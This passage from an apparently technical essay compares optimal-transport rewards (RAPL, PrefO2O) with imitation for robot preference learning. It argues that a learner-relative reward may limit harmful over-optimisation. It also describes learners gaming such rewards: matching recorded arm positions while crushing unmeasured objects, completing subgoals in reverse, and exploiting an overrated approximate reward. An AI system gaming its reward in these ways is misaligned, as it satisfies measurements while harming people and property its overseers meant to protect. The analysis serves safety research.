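A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts out of 15, so RAPL's apparent lead over 100 human rankings on two tasks is little evidence that it works better. Its advantage over other transport rewards is also smaller than in simulation, particularly for the chips. But its improvement over imitation is large on all three tasks. Imitation could not have produced that improvement, because the demonstrations contained the habits of whoever operated the robot, and even perfect matching would have reproduced those habits in the same proportions.

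More recent methods still need people to state preferences, but use transport to apply them to more data. *PrefO2O* (2026) describes transport plans as a way to carry preference labels from labelled trajectories to unlabelled ones. Its own method works across tasks and robot bodies by comparing distances within each, as Gromov–Wasserstein imitation does. The corridor and its mirror image have the same ordinary distances, so comparing those could turn a label favouring 2 over 4 into one favouring 4 over 2. *PrefO2O* instead compares distances in a learned representation of preferences, where 2 and 4 need not be symmetric.

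### The case for leaving the reward relative to the learner

A reward that depends on the learner may be an advantage for safety, although the discussion so far has treated this dependence as a defect. A value learner needs a reward that remains meaningful under strong optimisation. If nobody can provide one, it may be better to use a signal that stops changing the learner's behaviour once it resembles the demonstrator's.

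A learner following the frozen critic $f(x)=x$ goes past A to the end of the corridor. If the program keeps updating the critic, the slope reverses soon after the learner passes 3, and the learner moves back. The learner can't exploit an overrated position for long, because its visits become training data that lower the critic's value there.

Transport rewards with a fixed demonstration and ground cost have a similar property. Their highest possible total is zero, and a learner that copies the demonstration already reaches it, so a more capable robot cannot score higher. Tian and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the reward encourages the robot "to stay within the expert demonstration distribution".

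When the Wasserstein distance is small, the bound on imitation error means the learner can't do much better or much worse than the demonstrator under any reward that varies gradually with the ground cost. If people don't fully trust the machine, it may be reasonable to give up the chance of much better performance in exchange for protection against much worse performance.

But the argument applies only when the learner can match A's behaviour. With the trolley at 3, a learner at 2 and a learner at 4 are both one unit from A's behaviour, and the distance can never reach zero. An updated critic slopes upward from 2 to 3 when the learner is at 2, and from 4 to 3 when it is at 4. Depending on its values beyond 3, the critic could send the learner back and forth between 2 and 4. If the learner split its time equally, it would average 4.5 by A's true reward, half of what it would get by staying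 at 2. The signal therefore becomes unreliable when the learner can't match A, which is when it needs to know A's values.

The learner also matches only what the ground cost measures. A robot could reproduce every recorded arm position while crushing something that the state doesn't include. The learner that completes Huey and colleagues' subgoals in reverse also satisfies the measurements without doing what the demonstrator did. A capable learner would have more ways to do this.

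Correction through the learner's own visits comes too late if a visit does permanent harm. Overshooting A by one position, as in the circular training example, does little harm in a corridor, but a similar overshoot at the edge of a roof would do serious harm. The learner can make some of these mistakes in simulation instead, if the simulation is accurate enough.

A reward can discourage a learner from going beyond the demonstrator without changing as the learner changes. One example is minus the distance to the nearest recorded state. This reward ignores how often the demonstrator visited each state, so a learner imitating demonstrator B could spend all its time at 0 and still get the highest reward. If a neural network only approximates the reward, a strong optimiser could also push the learner towards states where the approximation is too high.

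The real-robot experiment suggests a compromise. Tian and colleagues learned the values from the user's rankings of behaviours that the imitation policy already produced. They limited how far optimisation could go by using an objective that measures each change against that original policy. This works when some demonstrators already hold the bag by its edges. If every demonstrator squeezed it in the middle, the policy might never produce a better grasp for the user to prefer.
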